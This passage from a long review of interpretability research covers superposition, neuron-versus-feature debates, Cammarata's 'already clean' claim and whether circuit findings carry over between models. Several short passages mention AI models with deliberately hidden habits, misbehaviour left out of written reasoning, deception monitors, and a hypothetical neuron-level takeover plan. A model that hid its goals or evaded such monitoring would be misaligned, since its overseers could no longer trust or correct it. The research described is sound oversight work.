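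But this makes the explanation depend on an assumption about how the model stores information, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks store some concepts in more complicated ways. A researcher who allows only rotations could miss those concepts. Even rotations sometimes gave a higher accuracy than the model itself had on the task, which suggests that some of that accuracy came from the mapping. Sutter and colleagues find the case for rotations intuitive here but say they can't justify it formally, and they advise deciding case by case.

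A third reply is that scientists routinely choose between theories that fit the same data. They prefer theories that are simple, cover many cases or make risky predictions, and philosophers call these qualities explanatory virtues. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have proposed using these virtues to judge explanations of neural networks. They think a good explanation compresses what it explains but must also help people understand it, which compression alone may not do (a zip file is shorter than the original document but no easier to follow).

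Virtues can rule out many bad explanations, including a φ that fails on new names. They are less useful for choosing between two good ones. "Either but not both" takes four operations (or, and, not, and), while "one without the other" takes five, so the first seems simpler. But if "and not" counts as a single operation, both take three. The choice then depends on how someone counts, which has nothing to do with the network. Training also doesn't select for the shortest formula, so the network might have learned the longer one. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, simplicity couldn't single out one explanation.

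*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits their evidence, instead of presenting one as if it were the only one. For the Dallas question, they would report both the two-step route through Texas and the direct link from Dallas to Austin. Researchers should also list the candidates they considered, because someone who compares only two algorithms has assumed that one of them is the answer. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to come up with explanations rather than test them.

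## What the parts of a model are: neurons or features

An explanation of a model has to refer to some parts, and researchers disagree about what those parts are. Neurons are the obvious candidates because the architecture already contains them. After 2020, many researchers decided that single neurons were too jumbled to study and turned to features that a second network extracts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued that this shift, which he had helped bring about, was a mistake.

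### The cat-and-car neuron

InceptionV1 is an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that one of its neurons responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They looked at the photographs that activated the neuron most, and had a program generate images to activate it as strongly as possible. These images seemed to show eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. The researchers concluded that the neuron wasn't responding to something that cats and cars have in common.

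A neuron like this is hard to use in an explanation. You can't tell from its activity whether the picture shows a cat or a car, and switching it off interferes with how the model processes both. InceptionV1's last layer seemed to be full of such neurons, and Cammarata recalls that almost none of them were easy to interpret.

Olah and colleagues also proposed an explanation for this. They had found a neuron that detected cars, and its connections spread out to several neurons in the next layer that mostly detected dogs. They inferred that the network was using the dog neurons to represent cars as well, so that it needed fewer neurons overall, and they called this superposition. Later layers can still tell a car from a dog as long as the two rarely appear in the same place.

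### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, worked out the idea on networks small enough to draw. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent five features. It can give each feature its own direction in the plane, spaced 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon. If feature i has strength x_i and direction d_i, of length 1, the two activations form the vector

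h = Σ_i x_i d_i

A later layer can estimate the strength of feature j by measuring how far h points in direction d_j:

r_j = d_j · h

The estimates interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions overlap by cos 72°, about 0.31, and non-neighbouring ones by cos 144°, about −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the five estimates are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. But the later layer can subtract 0.31 from each estimate and set any negative result to zero, which leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the rest.

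This can go wrong when two features are active together. With features 1 and 3 both at strength 1, the estimates are 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50 and −0.50. The same correction then leaves only feature 2, which was not active. So the pentagon is a good arrangement only if features are rarely active at the same time. If each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 1 in 1,000 inputs, but if each is active on 20%, this happens on more than a quarter of inputs.

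If feature 1 lies along the axis of one of the two neurons, that neuron's activation is 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for features 2 and 5, and −0.81 for features 3 and 4. The neuron responds to all five features, which need not be related, so superposition predicts polysemantic neurons. Superposition also allows far more features in larger layers, because two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.03.

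Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on artificial features and found that the networks did arrange them in shapes such as the pentagon. This shows that training can produce superposition when each feature is active rarely enough and the network has fewer dimensions than features. It doesn't show that superposition explains why neurons in real networks respond to unrelated things. The field's evidence for that explanation came from an image model that spread its car feature across neurons that mainly detected dogs.

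### Away from neurons, and partly back

If networks store features this way, studying neurons one at a time is close to hopeless, because features share neurons arbitrarily. Researchers first have to recover the features' directions, which is what sparse autoencoders are meant to do.

Two results from 2023 seemed to confirm that researchers were right to give up on neurons. A team at Anthropic studied a language model with a single layer, in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored the neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata started a project in which GPT-4 wrote a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL and tried to predict the neuron's activations from the description. By the project's most generous measure, this worked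 for about 1.7% of neurons.

Some evidence from the same year pointed the other way. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) trained simple classifiers to detect properties of a text from a limited number of neurons, sometimes only one. The language models' early layers seemed to represent many features in superposition, through combinations of neurons, but the middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property.

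Sparse autoencoders also turned out to have problems. *The Story So Far*, an overview of the field's methods, describes how features that had seemed clearly defined looked vaguer on closer inspection. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no visible connection to religion. Using features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally worked no better than simpler methods. Paulo and Belrose also found that two autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce largely different dictionaries.

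These failures made neurons look better by comparison. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that a circuit built from neurons needs no more of them than a circuit built from sparse autoencoder features. The machine learning conference ICML accepted the paper for 2026, so unlike most recent work in this dispute, it has passed peer review. Neurons also leave no error nodes, because they are parts of the model itself rather than approximations. But even when a circuit is small, researchers may not be able to say what each of its neurons does.

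### A second look at the same neuron

Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows to a point, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. The neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata told MIT Technology Review he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours.

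He also explains the cars among the dogs differently. If the network had stored the car there to save room, some later neuron should recover it from the combination. Cammarata says no neuron does. He adds that *Zoom In* showed only this one circuit, and that as far as he knows nobody has published another with the right shape. If he is right about the later neurons, this is a better argument than the one about V shapes, because superposition made a definite prediction here that failed.

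He proposes replacing superposition with "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one job and takes on related ones during training. One language-model neuron began by detecting "iy", came to detect "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Following the neuron through training shows how it got from "iy" to "do it yourself", but someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic.

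Cammarata thinks that the word "polysemantic" often describes the observer's understanding rather than the neuron. He describes a neuron that responded to the letters "pr", to apparent gibberish in web addresses and to some Bengali. The gibberish was Base64, a way of writing data as plain characters, and it decoded to words with "pr". The Bengali turned out to be related to "pr" as well.

But it is too easy to find something in common between any two things. The psychologists Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin pointed out in 1985 that plums and lawnmowers share endless properties, such as weighing less than 1,000 kilograms. If researchers can look for a shared property after seeing what a neuron responds to, they will find one for nearly every neuron. "V shapes" is a much better candidate than "weighs less than 1,000 kilograms" because it rules out many images, but it still has to predict something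 that the old description doesn't.

| New image | If the neuron detects cat faces or car fronts | If it detects V shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A car front with a V-shaped outline | Active | Active |
| A cat's face or car front with a rounded outline | Active | Inactive |
| The corner of a pool table | Inactive | Active |
| A snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive |

Only the two middle rows distinguish the readings. The pool table supports Cammarata's reading, and so do the foxes' faces that Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* mentions. The neuron doesn't respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, as both readings predict. A stricter test would be to write down the description, collect new images that fit each row, and sort them before anyone checks the neuron's responses. Otherwise it is hard to know how many V shapes the neuron ignored.

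The same method works for the "pr" neuron. When Base64 text begins with "pr" and another lower-case letter, it always begins with "cHJ", so the neuron may respond to those three characters as a separate pattern. Moving "pr" one letter later changes the code completely ("april" starts with "YXBy"). If the neuron still responded, this would suggest that the network had already decoded the text. If it responded only to "cHJ", people could reasonably disagree about whether it had one function or two.

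According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which have the V shape in common. The revised description is probably closer to the truth but harder to test. A neuron that detects cats and cars by their V shape might respond weakly to a pool table, and a weak response would fit the old description nearly as well.

It is also unclear how much this matters. A V-shape neuron is no more useful than a cat-or-car neuron for telling whether the network has recognised a cat, but its response to a picture of a bullet train is much easier to predict.

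Cammarata's strongest evidence about image networks comes from training new versions of InceptionV1. He retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons makes networks combine unrelated things in one neuron, the smaller versions should have had more such neurons. He found instead that their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all cars where a larger network had neurons for several kinds. Cammarata himself judged which neurons were easy to interpret, so it would be good to have other people sort the same neurons without knowing which network they came from.

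### From 1.7% to 90%

The essay's most quoted number comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Cammarata and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of the model's neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In many older networks a neuron's activation couldn't go below zero, or only slightly. Most current language models compute it as a product of two numbers:

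a = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer, g and u are weights, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as before. The factor with g acts as a gate. If g · x is 3, the gate is open, with a value of about 2.9, and the activation can be large and either positive or negative. It is about 5.7 if u · x is 2 and −5.7 if u · x is −2. If g · x is −3, the gate is nearly shut, and the same two values of u · x give activations of only about −0.3 and 0.3.

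The neuron then adds a · w to the token's vector, where w is a fixed list of weights. A positive activation adds a multiple of w and a negative one subtracts it. It is reasonable to describe the two poles separately, because they have opposite effects and may respond to very different text. But a neuron whose positive pole responded to days of the week and whose negative pole responded to tax law would count as two clean poles, although most people would say that the neuron does two unrelated things. Also, if 10% of poles lack a single main job, between 10% and 20% of neurons have at least one such pole.

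This is one of several reasons why nobody should subtract 1.7% from 90% and call the difference progress.

| | 2023 figure | 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|
| Result | About 1.7% | Roughly 90% |
| Model | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neurons | Poles |
| Standard | An automatic description predicts the activations well | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
| Investigator | GPT-4, in a fixed procedure | People, with newer AI tools |

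The two standards could give opposite results for the same neuron. If a neuron does a single thing but GPT-4 described it badly, the neuron fails the 2023 standard and passes the 2026 one. The same could happen to a neuron with one main function and several odd secondary ones, because the secondary functions would make the predictions less accurate.

Hindustan Times reports a fairer comparison. Cammarata re-examined GPT-2 XL with modern tools and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons had one main meaning. The margin of sampling error is only about 4 percentage points. So most of the increase remains when the model is the same, and it must come from better tools, a looser standard or both. Running the 2023 prediction test with the new descriptions would help separate the two.

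Cammarata says the share depends on where one sets the thresholds. Qwen3-32B has a neuron for the Titanic whose weak activations include other voyages and steam engines, which could count as one subject or three. A lot also depends on whether a researcher counts weak activations at all. Considering only strong activations, he thinks about 97% of the neurons in the sets he has looked at more closely are not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that these samples are small. He included an overall figure partly because early readers felt lost without one.

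Neel Nanda thinks the standard is too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports his view that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic, and that the work is interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon thought the work might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Both reacted more than three weeks before any technical paper came out, to an informal essay that its author calls a working hypothesis.

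Cammarata and Nanda both have employers with an interest in the field. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company that investors valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026 and that would benefit if people thought neural networks were easy to read. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that has spent years on other methods. Neither fact settles whether the Titanic neuron has one meaning. Some people commented on the essay before Goodfire published it, but it hadn't been through formal peer review, so readers have to rely mostly on its examples and Cammarata's judgement.

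### Testing the neurons of one language model

The technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 10 November. It also comes from Goodfire, and Cammarata is a co-author. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each feed-forward layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

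They first asked how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Weak activations are what make neurons look messy, and if they hardly matter, researchers can mostly ignore them.

Tigges and colleagues call the effect modest, but a 2.9% increase in loss may be more than it sounds. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 would remain however large the model became. The increase is then 0.058, or 19% of the 0.3 that training can reduce. If both exponents in the scaling law are 0.3, the damaged model is about as good as one trained with a third of the computing power. These figures are invented, and the real effect could be smaller or larger, but they show that the weak activations could be doing something useful even if the rise in loss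 is small.

Tigges and colleagues studied how many different things a neuron does. Besides looking at which texts activate a neuron, they traced which earlier neurons drive each activation and which later ones use the result, then grouped activations with similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A few were mixed, including a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes. This is a better way to count meanings than reading the texts and deciding whether they seem related, because it tests whether the model processes them in similar ways. But someone must still decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as the same mode.

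The paper includes random-direction baselines, which work like the null models researchers use to check whether a method finds structure even in a random network. A random direction mixes the activations of many neurons, and nothing in the architecture singles it out. If random directions had as few modes as neurons do, then having few modes would be no reason to think that neurons are the model's natural parts.

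Finally, they had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison for most neurons. A judge with that accuracy can still do badly when searching ordinary text for something rare. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of both active and inactive passages, the neuron will be active in only about 2% of the passages it picks out.

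A harder test used the description to simulate the neuron's strong activations, token by token. The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, and then put the simulated values in its place. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This figure is more informative than the 95%, because a description has to get the strength of the activation roughly right to help the model, and because it shows how far the simulation fell short.

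They also used the descriptions to write new text, and some of it activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This comes closest to the test needed for the V-shape reading, because the agents wrote the descriptions before the new texts existed and so couldn't have fitted the descriptions to them. But it tests only whether text that matches a description activates the neuron. A passage full of Colorado place names might activate the Colorado neuron very strongly without showing whether tornadoes activate it too.

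### What a neuron writes

On 23 November, Anthropic's Alignment Science blog published a different argument for neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focused more on what a neuron adds to the model's output than on what makes it active. Shone did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic.

Llama 3.1 8B has a neuron that is active for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the Gospel of John. The two are otherwise unrelated, and an automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention the name they share. But in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". Its activation is negative, so it does this by subtracting its output vector w. The neuron looks polysemantic if we consider only its inputs, even though its effect is very simple.

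Shone and Dunlap read these effects with the Jacobian lens, which turns a vector into a list of words that the vector makes the model more likely to output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This matters because researchers had worried that each layer might use its own code.

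The 1% doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. A neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector, so only a change of sign lets it push the output towards "John" in one sentence and in an unrelated direction in another. Counting meanings by output is therefore bound to give a lower number than counting them by input. The lens can also identify only concepts that fit into one token, which may hide some of the mixtures. The result is still useful to anyone who wants to change a model's output, since they need to know what a neuron will do when they switch it on.

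Facts turned out to be spread over many neurons. Researchers usually had to change a large number of neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, though those neurons were generally related to the fact. A researcher who can interpret individual neurons may therefore still need dozens of them to explain a single answer.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, use neurons in safety research. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find habits deliberately hidden in a model. Neurons need no extra training or labels, so doing nearly as well as trained methods is useful, though this is a weaker claim than saying that the network is already clean.

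### More models

All of the sparsity figures from Goodfire came from one model. On 28 November inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported a similar test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. The test fixed the damage at the same 2.9% rise in loss and asked how many neurons a model had to keep for each token. These are the results for four families of ordinary models, without experts:

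| Family | Sizes | Neurons kept per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that a model needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, which supports Goodfire on the question of whether neurons become more specialised. But the larger Gemma has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose, to 286,000. That number is the relevant measure for explaining what a model did with a particular token, and it is a lot of neurons to explain even if each has a perfect label.

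The test also showed that Goodfire's 7.8% depends on which neurons are counted and how they are ranked. The Qwen model has a shared expert that is active for every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. When the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule. Ranking all the neurons together instead of layer by layer reduces this to 12%.

Mixture-of-experts models may make neurons look more specialised than they are. An expert receives only the tokens that the router sends it, so in an expert that gets mostly computer code, almost any neuron will seem to respond to code. In two such models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's sorting with a standard method for grouping similar tokens, and the neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of the apparent specialisation came from the sorting. Inneratom-ai hasn't run this check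 on the model that Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

This is a first post under a pseudonym. It has not been peer reviewed and may contain mistakes. It also tests only one part of Goodfire's case, since each neuron could have a single clear function even if a model needed 286,000 of them for a token. Inneratom-ai says a study of the 90% claim itself will follow.

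### The neurons left over

Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each:

64 × 25,600 = 1,638,400 neurons

If 2–4% of these neurons' poles are not yet understood, that is between about 66,000 and 131,000 poles. Each neuron has two poles, so this is equivalent to between 33,000 and 66,000 whole neurons. About 229,000 more poles have two related jobs. For comparison, GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons in total.

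Whether the unexplained neurons matter depends on what they do. They could be rarely active, or left over from early training, with hardly any influence on the model's output. They could also be hard to understand because they do something that people have no concept for. A researcher could get some idea of how much they matter by switching them all off and measuring what the model can no longer do, which would be more informative than making the 90% figure more precise.

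Nanda's other objection would apply even if the remainder were zero. According to Hindustan Times, he worries that one can understand some of what a neuron does without any guarantee of a complete picture. To take a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks might together form part of a plan to take over the world. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion possible pairs of neurons, and labeling each neuron doesn't explain what any pair does.

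Superposition also seems almost unavoidable in a token's vector. Every neuron in Qwen3-32B adds its own vector w to the token's vector, which has only 5,120 entries. The model has 320 neurons for every dimension of that vector, so their directions have to overlap, much as five directions overlap in a plane. Even if Cammarata is right that each neuron has one function, the token's vector could still hold features in superposition. Later layers would then be subject to the same sort of interference as in the pentagon.

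*The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic essay on Cammarata's work, reports that Olah once said a large part of neural networks might be effectively unobservable, like dark matter. Cammarata had also been pessimistic about the field, but he now thinks that he and much of the field misread the early evidence. The new optimism may also need revising, because it rests mainly on a few models and on descriptions that AI agents wrote.

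Anthropic's interpretability team, which Olah founded, has meanwhile moved away from the question. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to more immediate work, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning and finding the cause. The change began well before Cammarata's essay, so it doesn't reflect a judgement about neurons. A monitor that detects signs of deception in time can be useful even if most of the model is unlabelled. But the team would still need to know about the other 66,000 neurons to claim that a model has no hidden plan.

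## Whether knowledge of one model carries over to the next

Most detailed findings about language models each come from a single model. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", and Cammarata's figure of 90% comes from Qwen3-32B. But people also want to know about the model they will use next year, which hasn't been trained yet.

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that no number of observed cases can prove a claim about unobserved ones. Scientists generalise anyway, and sometimes very few cases are enough. The philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out in 1955 that if one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have good reason to think that other pieces do too, but if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think that the other men are. Researchers who find a circuit in one language model often can't tell which kind of property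 they have found, so they don't know whether to expect the same circuit in other models.

### Few cases, soon replaced

There are thousands of language models, but they aren't thousands of independent cases. Nearly all of them are transformers, their developers draw on much the same web pages, and many are modified copies of other models. If n models have a correlation of ρ with one another on some property, then for estimating its average they are worth only this many independent models:

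n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between models (ρ) is 0.5, 20 models provide about as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones, and even a million provide no more than 2 would. The 0.5 is invented, and the true value will differ from property to property. But testing another close relative adds much less evidence than testing a model with different training data or a different design.

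The leading models also don't lead for long. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. From that month to June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks.

Peer review takes longer than that. ICLR, a large machine learning conference, took papers for its 2026 meeting in late September 2025, announced decisions in late January and met in late April. GPT-5 was still the leading model when the papers were due. By the time of the decisions, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro had overtaken it, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in the week of the conference. Journals are often slower. This is one reason so much of the dispute over neurons took place in blog posts and unreviewed papers.

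Epoch's figures somewhat exaggerate how quickly knowledge goes out of date. The index counts any model that raises the top score as a new leader, and GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by only about half a point, well within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro is also a version of GPT-5 that uses more computing power per answer, so much of what researchers learned about one probably applies to the other.

### Do different networks learn the same things?

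In 2020 Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those with different tasks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) quotes them on its consequences. If the hypothesis were true in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, they would have to study a handful of important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

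*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) claims that without universality, efforts to understand language models would be practically doomed, because every network could have its own way of doing the same task. This is too strong, since researchers could still study the most important models one by one, at great expense. And even if universality were necessary for the field to succeed, that wouldn't be evidence that it is true.

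In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues tested the hypothesis on small networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The simplest groups work like a clock, on which 9 + 5 = 2. A network can add a and b on a clock with n hours by turning numbers into angles and picking the answer c with the highest score:

score(c) = Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c) / n)

Each k is a speed at which the angles wind around the circle, and every term is at its maximum when c is correct. The networks consistently learned the same general method for combining elements, but the components they used (the values of k in the clock example) and the order in which they learned them varied from network to network. Researchers call this weak universality. Someone who had worked out one network would know what method to look for in the next, but would still have to find which components it used.

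Networks may also store the same features in different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) tested toy models and the small language model Pythia-70m, and concluded that networks trained from different random seeds learn the same features up to a rotation R:

d_B = R d_A

Suppose network A represents "Texas" by the direction (1, 0) and network B by (0, 1). A 90-degree rotation maps one direction onto the other, but their cosine similarity is zero, so they look unrelated when compared directly. If the same rotation also aligns all the other features, the networks differ only in their choice of axes. The paper predicts that, after correcting for the rotation, tools that read activations will carry over between networks better than tools that read weights.

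Pythia-70m's vectors have 512 entries, so a rotation has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 adjustable numbers. With that much freedom, a rotation could match many features by accident. The match is convincing only if it also holds for features that played no part in finding the rotation.

Neurons are harder to match between models. Each neuron applies its non-linear function separately, so two equivalent networks can have the same neurons in a different order, but one network's neurons generally can't be blends of the other's. In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs. Even if most neurons in one model have a single clear role, the neurons in its successor may have different roles, and researchers would have to label them again.

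*What, Where, and How* (2026) argues that universality shouldn't be treated as a single yes-or-no question. It studied models of computer code and found that the ranking of programming languages by how much circuitry they share was the same across models, but the amount shared was not. The ranking may therefore be a fact about the languages, while the amount depends on the model.

### Fifty training runs

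*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied how much depends on chance by repeating the training of Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each size had nine new runs plus the original, for 50 runs in all. Runs at the same size used the same code, settings and source texts, and differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and how the texts were ordered and grouped.

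Average accuracy was stable across seeds, with two exceptions. The timing of learning was also stable. Models of all sizes began to give non-random answers after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The researchers also trained probes to extract information such as parts of speech from the models' activations. The probes' success followed nearly the same path at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99.

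The answers to individual questions were much less stable. The researchers measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, where p_o is the share of questions on which two models agree and p_e is the share expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four options, chance agreement is about 25%, so two models agreed on roughly 62.5% of questions. They could have almost the same overall score and still give different answers to more than a third of the questions. These were small models that made many mistakes, and models that got 95% right could disagree on far fewer questions.

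Both exceptions were among the ten runs with 410 million weights. Their loss suddenly spiked during training, and their accuracy fell. Two out of ten is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, so the study doesn't show how common such failures are. But someone who had trained only one of those two would have badly misjudged what models of that size can do. Statistics of the weights showed that something was wrong well before the runs' scores fell. However, the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, and by then stopping a bad run would save little computation.

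Trott used the same collection to study attention heads that look back at the previous token. Where A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of attention that head h directs from token i to the one before it, he calculated the average over a sentence of n tokens:

R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) Σ_i A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n

These heads also emerged after about 1,000 steps. The strongest head's development correlated at 0.99 between models of the same size trained with different seeds, and at 0.95 between sizes. But its location varied. In the smallest models, it was sometimes in the third layer and sometimes in the fourth. Larger models developed such heads slightly earlier, and their heads became more selective.

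Trott suggests asking in which respects two circuits are the same. They might have the same function, form at the same time, sit in the same place, connect to similar parts or have a similar geometry. He thinks only the same function is strictly necessary. His own experiment measured where the heads attended, not what they contributed to the output, so it doesn't establish that they had the same function.

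Nobody has repeated such a study on the largest models, mainly because it would take so much compute. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so all 50 runs together took roughly 1.2 × 10²² operations. Epoch AI estimates that the single run for GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵, more than 5,000 times as many, though it labels this estimate speculative.

### One model, a family or the kind

A claim about one model needs a different sample from a claim about a family of models or about language models as a kind.

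| Claim about | Example | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| One model | In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Texas features can control the answer to the Dallas question | That model, with many prompts |
| A family | Pythia models start to look back at the previous token after about 2 billion training tokens | Several seeds at several sizes |
| The kind | Transformer language models develop induction heads | Several families with different data and designs |

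The formula for zero failures gives a rough idea of how large the sample has to be. If researchers find a circuit in all n of the models they examine, and those models are independent and chosen at random, the 95% lower bound on the share of models that have it is:

0.05^(1/n)

If every model in a random sample has a property, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all models that have it is 5% for a sample of one, 74% for ten, and 95% for 59. We can therefore learn a fair amount about other seeds of a model from testing ten, but very little about other model families, for which the ten seeds count more like a single case.

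Trott notes that the available language models aren't a representative sample of all possible models, because developers produce them for particular research or commercial purposes. He compares this problem to one in cognitive science, which has long relied too heavily on English speakers from Western industrialised countries. In the test of 23 open models, the number of neurons needed per token grew much faster with model size in some families than in others, so someone who studied only one family could easily have got the general trend wrong.

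Knowing why a mechanism forms can make up for a small sample of models. A program can predict text better by using what followed a word the last time it appeared, which helps explain why induction heads appear in models of many sizes. This reason applies to any model trained on text with repetitions. But a different architecture might get the same benefit in another way, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

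### What outsiders can study

The models that have led Epoch AI's index since GPT-5 are all closed, so outsiders can't inspect their weights. They can study open-weight models instead. According to Epoch, these have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. That is close enough for many purposes, but the lead usually changes hands two or three times in four months. Outsiders also need evidence that findings about an open model apply to a closed one, and they often can't get it.

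Even behavioural findings about closed models can be impossible to repeat. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in its March version to 51% in its June version. A paper that named only "GPT-4" could therefore have been about either. Developers now often offer dated versions, which let researchers repeat a study on the same model until the developer withdraws it. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a programming model that many published studies had used. After complaints, OpenAI kept the model available to researchers.

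Developers also produce much of the evidence about their own products. Anthropic's experiments on Claude are one example, and even Epoch's index partly relies on scores that developers report. These results may well be right, but the developers decide which experiments to run and which to publish.

Fully open models avoid most of these problems. In November 2025 the research institute AI2 released Olmo 3, with up to 32 billion weights, along with its training data, code and checkpoints from throughout its training. These allow checks and experiments that are impossible with the finished weights alone. Researchers who suspect that the model memorised a test question can search the training data for it, instead of prompting the model to reproduce the answer, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench. A tool called OLMoTrace finds passages in the training data that match a model's output word for word. If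 researchers find a circuit, they can use the checkpoints to see when it formed, then retrain a model without the texts they think caused it.

Olmo 3 is the best model for finding out why a mechanism forms, although it isn't one of the most capable models and retraining even a smaller version costs far more than most university groups can afford. The mechanism may not have formed the same way in a closed model, and often only the developer can check.

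### A narrowing window

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss university EPFL argued in a June 2026 *Science* editorial that the opportunity to understand AI is shrinking. *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026) quotes their warning that people may come to depend on systems they "can neither adequately understand nor effectively guide".

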